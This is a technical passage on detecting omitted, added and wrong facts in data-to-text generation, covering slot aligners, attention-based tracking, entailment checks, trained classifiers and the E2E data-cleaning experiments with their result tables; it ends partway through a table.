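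On the E2E data, Shen and colleagues measured how often the output contained the exact wording of an input value. Without the listener, the share ranged from 50% for family-friendliness to 98% for the type of venue. Reranking with the listener raised it for all six attributes. The output probably expressed the values more often than these shares show, because exact matching misses paraphrases. To check whether any second model would help, the researchers replaced the listener with another generator, and most overlap scores fell.

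Another method uses no separate listener. At each word, it compares the generator's word probabilities given the real input with those given a distractor, an artificial input that omits the real input's slots and fills the others with common values. It then raises the probability of words that fit the real input better than the distractor. This increased exact mentions for four of the six attributes, usually by less than the listener did.

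A reverse model recovers the input more literally, by generating a meaning representation from the text. *Learning to generate one-sentence biographies from Wikidata* (Chisholm, Radford and Hachey, 2017) used one only in training. The generator produced a sentence from database facts, and a second network converted the sentence back into facts. The networks shared parameters, so training the second also changed the generator. BLEU rose from 33.1 to 41.0, and the generated sentences mentioned more facts without being longer.

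Agarwal and colleagues adapted the idea for reranking. Their reverse model generates a meaning representation from each candidate, character by character. They then calculate the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn that representation into the original input, known as the edit distance.

For "Cotto is a place near The Bakers", a correct reverse model would write

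name[Cotto], near[The Bakers]

This has an edit distance of 22 from the input, the length of the missing slot with its comma and space. For "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers", the distance is only 11, because turning "coffee shop" into "pub" takes 11 edits. The distance thus depends on the length of the words and is a poor measure of how serious an error is. This doesn't matter in Agarwal and colleagues' system, which accepts only candidates with a distance of zero.

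That test depends on E2E inputs listing their slots in a fixed order, and it rejects a correct text if the reconstruction has even one wrong character. Agarwal and colleagues noticed that their generator tended to replace restaurant names in the test set with more frequent names from the training data. A reverse model trained on the same data could easily make the same mistake.

The reverse model can also accept a faulty text. If almost every venue near The Bakers in the training data were a coffee shop, the model could infer that the venue is a coffee shop from the neighbour alone, even when the text says only "a place". TGen's classifier and Shen and colleagues' listener could learn the same shortcut.

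### Hand-written slot aligners

A slot aligner finds the words in a text that express each slot, usually with hand-written rules. *A Deep Ensemble Model with Slot Alignment for Sequence-to-Sequence Natural Language Generation* (Juraska, Karagiannis and colleagues, 2018) describes Slug2Slug, the overall winner of the E2E Challenge, which reranks candidates with a slot aligner. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) concludes that sequence-to-sequence models are very capable but need reranking to produce high-quality results.

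Slug2Slug's aligner starts from a list of phrases for each slot. Hand-written rules add cases that the list does not cover well, such as currency symbols for the price range. The lexical database WordNet supplies synonyms and related words, so that "pasta", for example, can count as a mention of Italian food. The system multiplies the generator's score for each candidate by

N / ((missing slots + 1) × (added slots + 1))

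where N is the number of slots in the input. For the Cotto input, this factor is 3 for the correct text, 1.5 for a text with one missing or one added slot, and 0.75 for the pub if the aligner counts it as both. N does not affect the ranking, because it is the same for every candidate.

The first missing slot therefore halves the score. If the generator's score is an ordinary probability, halving it subtracts 0.69 from the log-probability, far less than the 100 that TGen subtracts. A text that lacks one slot still ranks above the correct one if it is more than twice as probable.

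Slug2Slug pools ten candidates from each of three neural generators. Juraska and colleagues first tried averaging the generators' probabilities at each word, but this lowered quality, probably because the generators had learned different sentence structures. On the validation data, the pooled system got 0.087% of slots wrong, fewer than any of the three generators alone. On the test set, it got 0.965% wrong, compared with 0.253% for the best single generator, which had a convolutional encoder. That generator handled "fast food" and "pub" more reliably, and both values were much more common in the test set. Its texts were in the pool, so the reranker apparently passed over many correct candidates. The mild penalty and gaps in the aligner's rules may partly explain this.

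A later aligner, which Juraska and Walker (2021), in *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, describe in detail, has separate rules for five types of slot:

| Type | Example | What the aligner looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Mac version: no | a phrase for the slot, and any negation that applies to it |
| Number | release year: 1997 | the number, or a short form such as '97 |
| Scale | rating: excellent | a word for the slot, with the value or a synonym such as "amazing" nearby |
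| Category | food: Italian | the exact value or a listed alternative, with looser matching as an option |
| List | platforms: Xbox, PC | each item separately, as for a category |

Negation is the hardest part. In "Though it's not available on Linux, it does have a Mac release", the word "not" comes before both systems but applies only to Linux. The aligner therefore checks whether a contrasting word, such as "but" or "though", separates the negation from the slot. It still made mistakes, such as reporting an error when a text about a game that is not on Steam expressed the wish that it were.

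Juraska and Walker checked the errors the aligner reported in the output of one generator per dataset. The aligner was right about 97% of 38 errors on ViGGO, all 173 on E2E and 95% of 176 on MultiWOZ. They also annotated samples of the output in full to look for errors it had missed. For E2E, the slot error rate was 3.98% according to the aligner and 3.91% (±1.73 percentage points) in the hand-annotated sample. This rules out a large number of missed errors, but not a moderate number. The aligner took dozens of hours to develop, but adapting it to a new domain mostly requires only assigning each slot to a type and adding synonyms.

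Such rules are less reliable on outputs from prompted language models. In *Controllable Generation of Dialogue Acts for Dialogue Systems via Few-Shot Response Generation*, Ramirez, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) found that slot-matching scripts often missed hallucinations. To catch more hallucinations, they joined the input values into a rough text, such as "Call of Duty: Advanced Warfare excellent Sledgehammer Games M for Mature", and measured each candidate's BLEU score against it. Invented content lowers this score because its words are not in the input, but function words and paraphrases lower it too. One of their ranking methods therefore uses the score only to choose among candidates with equally few slot errors.

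The researchers had a similar problem with dialogue acts. The language models produced utterances that fitted none of the nine acts in ViGGO, and the classifier labelled many of them with low confidence. They added a class called "other" and annotated another 1,000 outputs by hand.

### Reading slot mentions from the generator's attention

To avoid writing rules for each domain, Juraska and Walker also developed SEA-GUIDE, which tracks slot mentions during generation. It works with encoder-decoder models such as T5 and BART and uses the decoder's attention to the input, called cross-attention. At each step, cross-attention gives the input tokens weights that add up to 1. Several layers each compute these weights multiple times in parallel units called heads, and SEA-GUIDE takes the highest weight among the heads.

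Juraska and Walker compared these weights with texts about video games and found three useful patterns:

| Pattern | Layers | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word mention | lowest layer only | 0.9 | records a certain mention |
| Paraphrased mention | average of the lower half | 0.4 for T5-small, 0.3 for BART-base | records a tentative mention |
| Omitted slot | average of all layers, at the end of the text | 0.1 | deletes a tentative mention |

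The lowest layer mostly gives weight to input words that match what the decoder has just written. After "What is it about third", it gave a very high weight to "third" in the input, though the decoder's next word was "person". Higher layers give more weight to input words related to what may come next. Just before the decoder wrote "distasteful", they gave a high weight to the input word "poor", which shows that "distasteful" paraphrases "poor".

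However, a high weight in these layers can also belong to a slot that the decoder could have mentioned next but didn't. In one text, the decoder attended to the platform Xbox at several steps but never mentioned it. When it was about to end the text, it attended to Xbox again and to no other slot. SEA-GUIDE treats attention at this point as a sign that the text omitted the slot, and deletes the slot's recorded mention unless that mention was marked as certain.

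When all candidates are complete, SEA-GUIDE selects the one with the fewest errors and breaks ties by length-corrected log-probability. On ViGGO, SEA-GUIDE roughly halved the slot error rate of plain beam search for T5-small and BART-base. The thresholds came from tests on ViGGO, but Juraska and Walker used them on E2E and MultiWOZ without retuning. On a GPU, the method took 11–18% longer than reranking with the slot aligner.

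SEA-GUIDE has three main blind spots:

- For yes-or-no slots, the decoder often pays little attention to the value, so SEA-GUIDE tracks the slot's name instead. It accepted a text denying that a game runs on Linux although the input said that it does. This was its most common mistake.
- Repetitions are hard to detect, because the decoder may return to the same input token at several steps even when it mentions the slot only once.
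- Invented content has no corresponding input token, so there is no reason to expect a recognisable pattern in the cross-attention.

Most current language models have no separate encoder and therefore no cross-attention. Newer methods look for signs of invented content in their ordinary attention weights, but researchers do not yet agree on which weights are most informative. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) compares its method with Lookback Lens, which uses a small classifier to detect hallucinations from the ratio of attention on the given context to attention on the newly written text. Lookback Lens struggled with longer contexts, including those in data-to-text tasks, and the newer method did better with attention within the output alone. *AggTruth* (2025) instead uses only the attention from new tokens to the given passage.

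### Checking each fact with a language model

A developer can now simply ask a language model to check the text against the input, but this works poorly for omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested it on AI-drafted notes of medical consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often a language model scored the faulty note lower than the correct one. Across eight designs, the models scored the faulty note lower in 79–94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50–63% of pairs with an omission, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the question, taking votes and optimizing the prompt automatically did not solve the problem.

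It helped to have the model list the facts in the conversation and then check separately whether the note contained each one. This method found 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the correct ones. A single prompt describing the same procedure found 36.9% but raised false alarms on 6.2%. The step-by-step version and the best general judge gave opposite results in ten cases, and a physician on the research team agreed with the step-by-step version in all ten.

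The method still missed most omissions, and it failed when the note repeated the missing fact under another heading. Data-to-text generation should be easier, because the texts are usually much shorter and the input lists the facts to check.

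## Classifiers that judge the text against its input

Most of the classifiers described so far depend on a fixed list of slots. That works for restaurants, but not for WebNLG, where 5 of the 15 domains in the test data never occur in the training data, or for graphs of sentence meaning, which can contain almost any concept. Other classifiers read the input and the text together and predict whether they match. The program writes the input out as a string of words, so the classifier can compare even an unfamiliar attribute with the candidate.

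Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2017) built an early model of this kind in *Referenceless Quality Estimation for Natural Language Generation*. One recurrent network read the input, another read the text, and further layers used the results to predict a quality rating from 1 to 6. The researchers had only 2,460 ratings from crowd workers, so they created more training examples by removing, duplicating, inserting or replacing words in system outputs and human texts, and lowered the rating for each error. With these examples, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. The overlap scores they tested all had correlations below 0.1 with the actual ratings.

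All these classifiers face a shortage of labelled errors. A data-to-text corpus pairs inputs with texts that are supposed to be correct, and a classifier trained only on correct pairs would learn to accept everything. Researchers therefore create errors by changing the input or the text, or collect mistakes from a generator.

### Changing the input

Agarwal and colleagues created faulty examples by editing the meaning representation rather than the text. For example, "Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers" correctly expresses an input with three slots. The sentence omits the area if area[riverside] is added to the input, and contains an extra venue type if eatType[coffee shop] is removed. To train a classifier for omissions, the researchers added each absent slot in turn, with a value drawn according to its frequency in the data, and copied the original pairs until there were as many correct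 examples as faulty ones. The classifier was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Its seven features came from matching the value of each slot except the name against the text.

This method has the advantage of keeping every sentence in natural English, so the classifier can't use odd wording to recognise an error, but it also gets no examples of repetition or clumsy sentences. Adding and removing slots also produces no examples of wrong values, although replacing a slot's value would.

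The bigger problem is that the method assumes the original pairs are correct. Using a matching script, Dušek and colleagues found a slot error rate of 17.69% in the original E2E training data, and Agarwal and colleagues noticed omissions in the human texts. If a crowd worker wrote "a place" for the coffee shop, the text omits the venue type, but the method labels the pair correct. If the method then removes the venue type from the input, the pair becomes correct, but the method labels it an addition.

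In *XQDT*, Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026) start from cleaner data and edit the input more carefully. Their classifiers are language models with up to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned to list every omitted, extra and incorrect fact. To create omissions, the researchers add facts to the input that share a name or property with the original, because an unrelated fact would be too easy to notice. To create incorrect facts, they replace one part of a triple or swap its subject and object. They checked 180 of these examples by hand and found the intended error valid in 169, but 26 examples, about one in seven, contained another, unlabelled error.

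In *FactSpotter*, Zhang, Balalau and Manolescu (2023) train a classifier to judge each fact separately. They make 90% of their faulty examples by changing the fact and the other 10% by deleting the relevant words from the text. The classifier reached 95–99% accuracy on test pairs made in the same way. It only checks whether the text states the input's facts, so it cannot detect additions. Unlike Lango and Dušek's critic, it can guide a generator towards facts still missing from the text by raising the score of tokens that introduce them.

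### Changing the text

Harkous and colleagues kept the input and damaged the text instead, to train the classifier in DataTuner. Suppose the input is

name[Cotto], eatType[coffee shop], food[English], near[The Bakers]

and the human text is "Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers. It serves English food." Their rules could then produce these examples, one for each of the classifier's five labels:

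| Label | Rule | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | keep the text | Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers. It serves English food. |
| Omission | delete the shortest sentence | Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers. |
| Repetition | copy a sentence to a random place | It serves English food. Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers. It serves English food. |
| Hallucination | insert a sentence from another training text | Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers. The Mill is cheap. It serves English food. |
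| Value error | replace a value with another from the same input | Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers. It serves coffee shop food. |

The rules need no knowledge of restaurants, so they work for any dataset. But many of the errors they create are cruder than those of a neural generator. A generator is more likely to write "a place" than to drop a whole sentence, and when it adds false information, it rarely mentions a different restaurant. The value rule cannot change the coffee shop to a pub, because "pub" is not in the input. The value rule is more realistic for WebNLG, because swapping values in an input with several people or places can produce a plausible false statement.

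The classifier is RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model with 355 million parameters. It takes the input and the text as one sequence, with separate markings for the two parts. Its attention layers can compare any word in one part with any word in the other. A final layer computes a probability for each of the five labels from the vector at the first position.

On synthetic test errors, the classifier's F1 score was 97% for WebNLG and LDC2017T10, and 98% for the cleaned E2E data and ViGGO. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged here over the five labels. For the label "omission", precision is the share of texts given that label that are omissions, and recall is the share of omissions that receive it.

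These scores mainly show that the classifier learned the rules, because the same rules produced the test errors. It could find many of those errors without understanding the input, by noticing a duplicate sentence, a second restaurant name or a phrase like "coffee shop food". Two of the researchers also labelled 120 texts per dataset as accurate or faulty, and the classifier agreed with them on 87.5–92.5%. They chose many texts on which the classifier and a hand-written script disagreed, so agreement on ordinary outputs may well be higher.

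Even so, the classifier did better than the scripts, whose results matched the researchers' judgments on 73.3% of the WebNLG texts, 75.0% of the E2E texts and 88.3% of the ViGGO texts. The classifier accepted 94.7% of the human-written WebNLG texts, while the script accepted only 41.2%, partly because people write "UK" where the input has "United Kingdom". Reranking with the classifier also slightly raised crowd workers' accuracy ratings on all four datasets.

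Other studies confirm that scores on synthetic errors are a poor guide. Lango and Dušek trained one critic on words taken from other human texts and another on likely next words from a general language model. Their F1 scores on synthetic errors were 97% and 80%, but they reduced serious hallucinations almost equally during generation. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues compared two sizes of the language model Qwen3. The larger was slightly better on synthetic WebNLG errors (an F1 of 91.7% against 90.9%), but its scores correlated much less with a small set of human ratings (0.70 against 0.90).

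### Collecting a generator's mistakes

If artificial errors are too crude, a developer can try to obtain realistic ones from a generator. Batra, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Building Adaptive Acceptability Classifiers for Neural NLG*, used several methods:

- They trained weak generators on a quarter of the data and had them write texts for the rest.
- They added random noise to the scores during beam search.
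- They blanked out words in human texts and had the language model BART fill the gaps. One version of BART was unchanged, while another had first learned to repair damaged texts from the same dataset.

For example, in one human-written text about a monument, Cumberland County is north of the monument's county. Gap-filling changed the text to place the monument's county west of Cumberland. DataTuner's rules would rarely produce a fluent sentence with a wrong value like this.

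These methods don't always produce an error, because a filled gap may yield a good paraphrase. Batra and colleagues therefore sorted the texts automatically. For gap-filled texts, they used BLEU and an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. They labeled a new text acceptable if the model predicted that it and the human text each followed from the other, and unacceptable if the model clearly predicted otherwise. They discarded uncertain cases. For the weak generators' texts, they checked whether a reverse model could recover the exact input from them. Classifiers trained without this sorting had F1 scores 1.4 to 5 points lower.

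The final classifier was RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of DataTuner's model, with the labels "acceptable" and "unacceptable". An acceptable text had to be grammatical as well as correct. The next table gives the average F1 score for the two labels on texts that people had judged. The gap-filling column is for the version of BART adapted to the dataset.

| Test texts | DataTuner's rules | Gap-filling | Both |
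|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 76.2 | 77.8 | 78.0 |
| Cleaned E2E | 63.1 | 62.6 | 64.2 |
| ViGGO | 80.1 | 79.1 | 81.7 |
| Weather reports | 74.4 | 76.3 | 80.2 |
| Alarm replies | 48.2 | 66.2 | 64.1 |

On the alarm data, the classifier trained on the rules detected none of the 102 unacceptable replies in a test set of 1,470 short replies. With gap-filling it detected about a third, but half of its warnings were false. One unacceptable reply was "august 7th. for what time?" The most similar training example from the realistic methods was "july 5th. for what time?", while the most similar one from the rules was "august august. for what time?" A classifier can reject the example from the rules for its wording alone, but it has to check the date to reject the other.

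The advantage on E2E and ViGGO is small, and the test texts for these datasets came from deliberately weakened generators, so their errors may not represent those of a good generator. Training on realistic errors also did not close the gap between performance on synthetic and real texts. On validation data, the best classifiers ranked an acceptable text above an unacceptable one in 97–99.9% of pairs, yet their F1 scores on the human-labelled texts were between 66% and 82%. The two measures are not directly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the test texts were much harder.

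The critics that Lango and Dušek trained on a generator's mistakes helped little, perhaps because the researchers counted departures from the human text as errors without checking their meaning. The errors in their training data therefore probably included harmless paraphrases. Batra and colleagues reduce this problem by sorting generated texts with an entailment model. The model compares each text with the human one and not with the input, so mistakes in the human texts remain. A classifier fitted to one generator may also need new training data when the generator changes.

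More recently, researchers have used language models to write the errors. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) describes a method for checking claims against documents. A language model splits a claim into separate facts and writes some documents that support the claim and others that do not. This can produce more varied errors than fixed rules, but the labels depend on how well the model follows its instructions.

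### Checking for entailment in both directions

Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, avoided synthetic errors by using an existing entailment model. Such a model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. They used a version of RoBERTa-large trained on MultiNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs, and did not train it further.

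Their method has three steps:

1. Turn each input fact into a sentence with a template, such as "Blue Spice is a pub".
2. Use the generated text as the premise and each fact in turn as the hypothesis. If a fact does not follow, the text omits it.
3. Use all the facts together as the premise and the text as the hypothesis. If the text does not follow, it contains a hallucination.

In one example, the input contains two facts, that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is by the riverside. The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The model gives a probability of 0.97 that the riverside location follows from the text, but only 0.04 that the pub does, so it counts that fact as missing. In the other direction, it gives a probability of 0.11 that the text follows from the two facts, because neither mentions children. The lowest of the three probabilities, 0.04,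 serves as a confidence score for the whole text.

A wrong value usually fails both checks. If a text calls the coffee shop Cotto a pub, it doesn't follow from the text that Cotto is a coffee shop, or from the input that Cotto is a pub. A repetition passes both checks, because stating a fact twice doesn't change what follows from it. The model also tended to accept ungrammatical texts with the right content.

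The method's verdicts matched those of the hand-written script on 93.3% of 13,230 outputs from the E2E Challenge. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 disagreements and judged the entailment model correct in 45 and the script correct in 34. The entailment model rejected "adult only" as a paraphrase of "not family-friendly", since one does not strictly imply the other. The script missed the phrase "for all the family" and did not flag invented praise such as "beautiful".

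The choice of templates affects the results a good deal. Agreement on E2E fell to 87.4% with a single universal template, which produces sentences like "The food of Cotto is English". For WebNLG, the researchers extracted templates from the training texts, and some were unsuitable. For example, a template that produces "René Goscinny was French" also produces "… was United States". Agreement with crowd workers on WebNLG was only a little over 75%, although the researchers judged the model correct in 42 of 100 disagreements.

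An existing entailment model may also struggle with other kinds of text. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) cites earlier findings that such models transferred poorly to checking news summaries. One reason is that the premise is longer. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020) reports that a model trained on MultiNLI ranked pairs of single sentences reasonably well, but not summaries of whole documents. Data-to-text inputs are usually a few short facts, and the number of facts made little difference to the method's accuracy on either WebNLG or E2E.

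*Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation via NLI Fine-Tuning* (Soto Martinez, Parmentier and Gardent, 2025) adapts the method to several languages by training an entailment model on edited inputs. The model estimates what share of the text the input supports and what share of the input the text expresses. If an input has three facts about the astronaut Alan Bean, and a text states one of them plus his part in the Apollo 12 mission, which is not in the input, these shares are 1/2 and 1/3. Across seven languages, the fine-tuned models' scores correlated positively with automatic measures that use human references. Without fine-tuning, the same multilingual model's scores correlated negatively or not significantly with these measures.

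The 2020 entailment method is still competitive in English when it has good templates. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues tested it on E2E outputs labelled by crowd workers. It detected texts with missing information with an F1 of 77.5%, while their own fine-tuned models reached at most 76.0%. The best of those models had scored over 98% on synthetic E2E errors. For added information, the entailment method reached 31.8% and their models at most 24.1%, but the crowd workers hardly agreed on which texts contained additions.

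### How the classifiers compare with expert labels

Dušek and Kasner also compared five checkers on 400 expert-labelled outputs from variants of TGen. The published rates imply that 38 of these texts were faulty and 362 correct. The last column gives accuracy on 200 human-written texts.

| Checker | Faulty texts caught | Correct texts flagged | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy, human texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
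| Slug2Slug's aligner | 38 | 0 | 1.000 | 100% | 76.5% |
| E2E matching script | 38 | 2 | 0.950 | 99.5% | 88.5% |
| Entailment, specific templates | 36 | 7 | 0.837 | 97.8% | 70.0% |
| Entailment, universal template | 37 | 66 | 0.359 | 83.3% | 64.0% |
| TGen's classifier | 38 | 289 | 0.116 | 27.8% | 43.5% |

The hand-written tools did best on these outputs, but the test favoured them. Dušek and colleagues analysed the 400 texts and found missing slots but no added or wrong ones. Slug2Slug's aligner could therefore get a perfect score even though it checks only for the input's slots and is not designed to detect hallucinations. On the more varied human texts, it caught only 55% of the faulty ones. The entailment model also did much worse on the human texts, partly because the venue type "restaurant" is often unclear in them. When the researchers ignored that value, the model's accuracy rose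 from 70.0% to 76.5%.

TGen's classifier caught every faulty output but also flagged 289 correct ones. Its accuracy was 27.8%, whereas always answering "correct" would have scored 90.5%. This is partly because the classifier accepts a text only if all its slot decisions are right. E2E test inputs have about seven slots on average. If the classifier recognised each slot 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would accept only 21% of correct texts, close to the actual 20%. Another reason is that it was trained on human texts, which often omit slots.

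### Why a classifier that flags too much can still rank

Reranking only compares candidates, so a false alarm that affects all of them equally doesn't change their order. Suppose TGen's classifier never recognised "near The Bakers" as a mention of the neighbour. For the four Cotto candidates, it would find one error in the correct text and at least two in each of the others, so the correct text would still rank first.

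This works only if the selection rule compares error counts. A rule that needs an accepted text would have to use its fallback. A single-verdict classifier like DataTuner's has the same problem if it flags every candidate, but the system could instead rank the texts by the probability of the label "accurate". Dušek and Kasner's confidence score would also allow such a ranking, but they left reranking for future work.

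False alarms do harm when they affect only some candidates. If the classifier recognised "close to The Bakers" but not "near The Bakers", a correct text that uses "near" could tie with a faulty text that uses "close to". The generator's probability would then break the tie, and it may be higher for the faulty text. Correct detections seem to outweigh these false alarms, since reranking with TGen's classifier removed most of the generator's slot errors on the original E2E data.

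The classifier also accepted none of the 38 faulty texts, but this sample is too small to rule out false acceptances. A classifier that accepts 5% of faulty texts would still reject all 38 about one time in seven.

Ranking ability therefore needs its own test. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) uses one with 373 news sentences, each paired with a correct and an incorrect summary sentence, and counts how often a method scores the correct one higher. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) found that as an entailment model trained, its classification accuracy rose steadily while its accuracy at ranking summaries fluctuated widely. A developer who picked the version with the best classification accuracy could easily end up with a worse reranker.

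## Learned and oracle rerankers compared on the same generator

How well a reranker chooses is easiest to see when the generator stays the same and only the choice among its candidates changes. Dušek and colleagues ran such an experiment in their 2019 study of semantic noise, using TGen's small recurrent generator and the E2E restaurant data. They compared three versions of the system:

- Without a reranker, TGen outputs the most probable text that beam search finds.
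- The learned reranker is TGen's own slot classifier. The notes released with the data, *Cleaning Semantic Noise in the E2E dataset* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser), specify that it learned from the same training data as the generator.
- The oracle reranker replaces the classifier with the matching script that also calculates the slot error rate in the evaluation.

TGen ran with its default settings for the E2E Challenge, including the beam width of 10 that Dušek and colleagues give in the Challenge report. All three versions shared the same generator parameters, so a lucky training run could not favour one reranker over another. The researchers trained the system on the original data and on a cleaned version, and averaged the results over five runs. On the original test set, they were:

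| Training data | Reranker | BLEU | NIST | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | Slot error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 63.37 | 7.72 | 41.99 | 68.53 | 1.94 | 15.94% |
| Original | learned | 66.41 | 8.56 | 45.07 | 69.17 | 2.23 | 4.27% |
| Original | oracle | 67.06 | 8.59 | 45.83 | 69.73 | 2.27 | 1.80% |
| Cleaned | none | 65.87 | 8.64 | 44.20 | 67.51 | 2.17 | 0.97% |
| Cleaned | learned | 66.24 | 8.69 | 44.66 | 67.85 | 2.22 | 0.12% |
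| Cleaned | oracle | 65.97 | 8.66 | 44.45 | 67.59 | 2.19 | 0.03% |

With the original training data, the learned reranker removed 73% of the slot errors and the oracle removed 89%. Cleaning the data removed 94% without any reranker. With the learned reranker, cleaning lowered the slot error rate from 4.27% to 0.12%, a 97% reduction.

### What a better classifier could still gain

The difference between 4.27% and 1.80% is what a better classifier could have gained from the same candidates. The remaining 1.80% comes from the candidates themselves. The error counts show the same split in whole texts. The test set has 630 inputs with 4,352 slots, and the counts are again averages over five runs:

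| Training data | Reranker | Added | Missing | Wrong value | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2.8 | 686.2 | 4.8 | 192.2 (30.5%) |
| Original | learned | 6.0 | 178.8 | 1.2 | 496.4 (78.8%) |
| Original | oracle | 1.6 | 76.2 | 0.4 | 558.2 (88.6%) |
| Cleaned | none | 8.8 | 24.2 | 9.0 | 591.6 (93.9%) |
| Cleaned | learned | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 624.8 (99.2%) |
| Cleaned | oracle | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 628.6 (99.8%) |

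The oracle's 88.6% is also the share of inputs whose candidate list contains at least one text that the script judges correct. With the original training data, the learned reranker left about 134 faulty texts. In 62 of these cases the list contained a correct text that the classifier failed to select, and in the other 72 it contained none. Improving the classifier and improving the candidates were therefore about equally worthwhile.

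The 1.80% is specific to this generator and beam width. Juraska and Walker later made a similar comparison with pretrained models, also with a beam width of 10. Their hand-written slot aligner both selected and scored the texts, so it played the role of the oracle. SEA-GUIDE, their reranker based on the generator's attention, selected without it. These are the slot error rates:

| Dataset and model | Beam search alone | SEA-GUIDE | Aligner as reranker |
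|---|---|---|---|
| E2E, T5-small | 2.85% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| E2E, BART-base | 3.39% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| E2E, T5-base | 3.94% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| MultiWOZ, T5-small | 1.06% | 0.60% | 0.41% |
| MultiWOZ, BART-base | 1.12% | 0.63% | 0.40% |

Their aligner also counts repetitions, so the rates are only roughly comparable with TGen's. Still, almost every list of E2E candidates from these models must have contained a correct text. On MultiWOZ, which covers seven domains, about two thirds of the errors that SEA-GUIDE left also remained when the aligner did the reranking, so better candidates would have helped more there than a better reranker.

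For TGen trained on cleaned data, the learned reranker and the oracle differ by fewer than four errors in 4,352 slots, or 0.09 percentage points. This gap is too small to interpret because the script itself misreads about 0.07% of the slots in TGen's outputs.

### Where the noise came from and how the script removed it

The crowd workers who wrote the E2E texts were told to express every slot but were not penalized for skipping one. They earned two cents per text and were expected to spend 20 seconds on it. For a fifth of the data, they saw pictures instead of written slots, and the difference between a restaurant and a pub is hard to show in a picture. Dušek and colleagues checked 50 texts for the Challenge report and found that 11 omitted some of the input and 9 added something to it. In samples of the same size from two older restaurant datasets, they found three texts with additions and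 none with omissions.

Dušek and colleagues cleaned the data by correcting the inputs rather than the texts. Their script searched each text for phrases that express the possible values, then changed the input to match. In one of their examples, the input describes Cotto as a cheap coffee shop by the riverside, with three further slots. The crowd worker's text placed it in the city centre and left out the price, so the script changed the area to the city centre and deleted the price range from the input. The input and text then matched, though they no longer described the original venue. A program can make these corrections automatically, whereas rewriting the text to fit the input would require a reliable generator.

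The researchers then removed training examples whose new inputs also occurred in the test set, leaving 33,525 of the 42,061 texts. The number of distinct inputs still rose from 4,862 to 8,362, because texts that had shared an input now often had their own.

### Why cleaning did more than reranking

A generator trained on cleaned data and used without a reranker made fewer slot errors (0.97%) than the oracle reranker did with candidates from a generator trained on the original, noisy data (1.80%). Noise in the training data affects the probabilities used to generate every candidate. If the training texts often omit the price range, the generator learns that mentioning it is optional, and every candidate from beam search can leave it out. Training on the original data left 72 inputs with no correct candidate, while training on the cleaned data left only 38 inputs for which the generator's first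 choice was wrong. The learned reranker is also limited by its classifier, which is trained on the same noisy pairs.

The cleaned inputs are more varied as well as more accurate, so variety could explain part of the improvement. Dušek and colleagues think accuracy was responsible, because cleaned training data also helped on a cleaned test set, where the training and test inputs were equally varied. This doesn't fully separate the two explanations, since the generator trained on the original data had still seen less varied inputs. Dušek and colleagues planned further experiments that would change accuracy and variety separately.

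Cleaning the training data only slightly improved one generator, a semantically conditioned LSTM. This 2015 design has a gate that tracks which slots the text still has to mention. Its slot error rate fell from 31.51% with the original data to 29.37% with the cleaned data. The researchers suspect that the design needs placeholders for more of the values than the E2E setup provided.

The results on the cleaned test set were:

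| Training data | Reranker | BLEU | NIST | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | Slot error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 36.85 | 5.38 | 35.14 | 55.01 | 1.60 | 10.31% |
| Original | learned | 39.23 | 6.02 | 36.97 | 55.52 | 1.76 | 4.05% |
| Original | oracle | 40.25 | 6.14 | 37.50 | 56.19 | 1.82 | 2.24% |
| Cleaned | none | 40.19 | 6.05 | 37.38 | 55.88 | 1.81 | 1.72% |
| Cleaned | learned | 40.73 | 6.17 | 37.76 | 56.09 | 1.85 | 0.87% |
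| Cleaned | oracle | 40.51 | 6.12 | 37.61 | 55.98 | 1.83 | 0.70% |

These scores cannot be compared with those on the original test set. The 4,693 human texts are the same, but they are now divided among 1,847 inputs instead of 630, so each output has far fewer references to match. The drop in BLEU from about 66 to about 40 therefore does not mean the texts became worse. The inputs also changed, which is why the slot error rate falls for the generator trained on the original data and rises for the one trained on cleaned data.

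Results within the table can be compared with each other. Cleaning the training data without using a reranker again beats using the oracle reranker with noisy training data. With cleaned training data, the learned reranker left about 96 faulty texts, and the oracle could have corrected only 17 of them, so most of the remaining errors came from the generated candidates rather than the learned reranker's choice among them.

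### Why omissions dominated

To find out which kind of noise mattered, Dušek and colleagues also cleaned the training data partially. In one version, they only deleted slots that the text did not express. In another, they only inserted slots that the text expressed but the input lacked. The slot error rates on the original test set were:

| Training data | No reranker | Learned | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
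| Original | 15.94% | 4.27% | 1.80% |
| Only additions corrected | 13.09% | 3.09% | 1.45% |
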